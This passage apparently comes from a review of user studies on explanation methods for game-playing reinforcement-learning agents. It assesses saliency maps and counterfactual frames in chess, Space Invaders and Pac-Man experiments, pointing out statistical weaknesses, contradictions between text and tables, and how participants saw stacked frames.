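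| Maps of the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, after Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper's text describes the maps in the last row as marginally better than no map, but the table shows they were much worse. The paper reports no significance test for these results and does not explain how puzzles were assigned to conditions. With an even split, each condition would have about 150 attempts, and differences this large would be unlikely to come from chance alone if the players and puzzles were well balanced.

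These results show that a bad map can be worse than none, but they are weaker evidence that people understood the chess program. The map explained the winning move, so the pieces it highlighted gave the player a hint. A strong chess player could probably have helped just as much by marking the same pieces by hand.

The study also has limited relevance to video games. A chess program receives a board position instead of a stack of frames, and chess pieces have no velocity. The players were experienced and had over a minute to study a still picture.

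### Finding a fault with counterfactual frames

Olson and colleagues tested whether generated counterfactual frames helped 60 people decide which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship but scored almost as well as the normal one. People first watched both agents play and gave an answer. They then studied 20 game frames, each next to an altered frame meant to make the agent act differently, with the changes highlighted.

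Half the people saw altered frames drawn by a generator. The others saw real frames from a large collection of recorded play, chosen because the network represented them similarly to the original frame but had taken a different action. Everyone then saw a chart of their own judgements about what each agent paid attention to, and answered again.

| Altered frames | Correct before | Correct after |
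|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Everyone saw the videos first, as in the Breakout survey. But here the second group also had another chance to answer and did no better, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain the first group's gain. The drop from 19 to 14 was not statistically significant. According to one passage in the paper, the real frames also helped people significantly, but this contradicts the paper's table.

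The method was well suited to this fault because the generated frames never moved the faulty agent's ship, while other objects often changed. People could therefore find the fault by looking for what stayed the same. After seeing these frames, 60% of the group correctly identified what was wrong with the agent, which none of them had done from the videos.

The frames could help in this way without being valid counterfactuals. In the tests Huber and colleagues ran for *GANterfactual-RL*, described earlier, frames made by the same method rarely made these two agents take the intended action.

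Huber and colleagues also gave people the harder task of picking out the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They analysed the answers of 81 people, who were shown three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. Each person saw five important moments per agent, and those in the two counterfactual groups could move a slider to blend each frame into an altered one. People earned a point for each agent they got right.

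The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older generation method and 1.65 with the new one, which did significantly better than both alternatives. However, the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the new method's group and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any counterfactual frames, which could not apply to people who had none. The people who remained in the new method's group may therefore have been more attentive.

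Understanding the agents' strategies did not help people choose an agent for a particular goal. The ghost-fearing agent survived about nine times as long as the agent trained on the ordinary score, but earned less than half as many points. Someone who recognised its caution could still wrongly expect it to score the most points.

### When an explanation only seems helpful

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing whether it did. All 60 people in the study by Olson and colleagues called the explanations useful, including the group whose answers had not improved. In the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw the older method's frames scored higher on average than those who saw none, but gave lower satisfaction ratings (3.20 compared with 3.77 out of five). Some complained about visual flaws in the frames.

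Instructions can also make a map more persuasive than it should be. Anderson and colleagues told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it encourages people to assume that a highlighted object means the same thing to the network as it would to a person. In pilot tests for the 2021 Pac-Man study, some people thought widely spread highlights were a sign of a good agent because it was considering more information. Huber and colleagues believed that such an agent had not learned what was important. The many untested claims in the survey by *Exploratory Not Explanatory* suggest that experts can be too trusting as well.

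Adding text to the maps might prevent some misreadings, and Huber and colleagues planned to do this. But text can also introduce claims that the map does not support. For example, Iyer and colleagues suggested generating sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost". An object map can show that removing the ghost changes a Q-value, but "to avoid" attributes a purpose to the agent, which would need separate evidence.

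### What people saw of the frame stack

Four of the seven studies used agents with stacked frames, but people saw the stack in different ways.

| Study | Agent's input | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | One frame per step, plus memory | Video with a map over each current frame |
| Iyer and colleagues | Four frames | Three screenshots or three maps, from different moments |
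| Anderson and colleagues | One state, in seven layers | The game map, with saliency maps for some groups |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | Four frames | Video with the newest frame's map, blended between decisions |
| Puri and colleagues | One chess position | The board, with or without a map |
| Olson and colleagues | Four frames | The newest frame, which played all four as an animation when clicked, and one altered still |
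| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | Four frames | The newest frame and one altered still |

The method in the 2021 Pac-Man study produced a map for each of the four frames, but people never saw the three older maps as such. If an agent had used a ghost's earlier position to work out which way the ghost was moving, the video would not have shown this. The animation in the Space Invaders study showed movement, but the altered frame beside it was a still image.

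None of these studies therefore tested whether people can tell from an explanation that an agent uses motion. A study could test this by showing people the four frames side by side, each with its own map, and asking them to predict the agent's move when the ball reaches the same point from a different direction. Their predictions would be checked against the agent's actual moves, so people could not score well just by finding the maps convincing.
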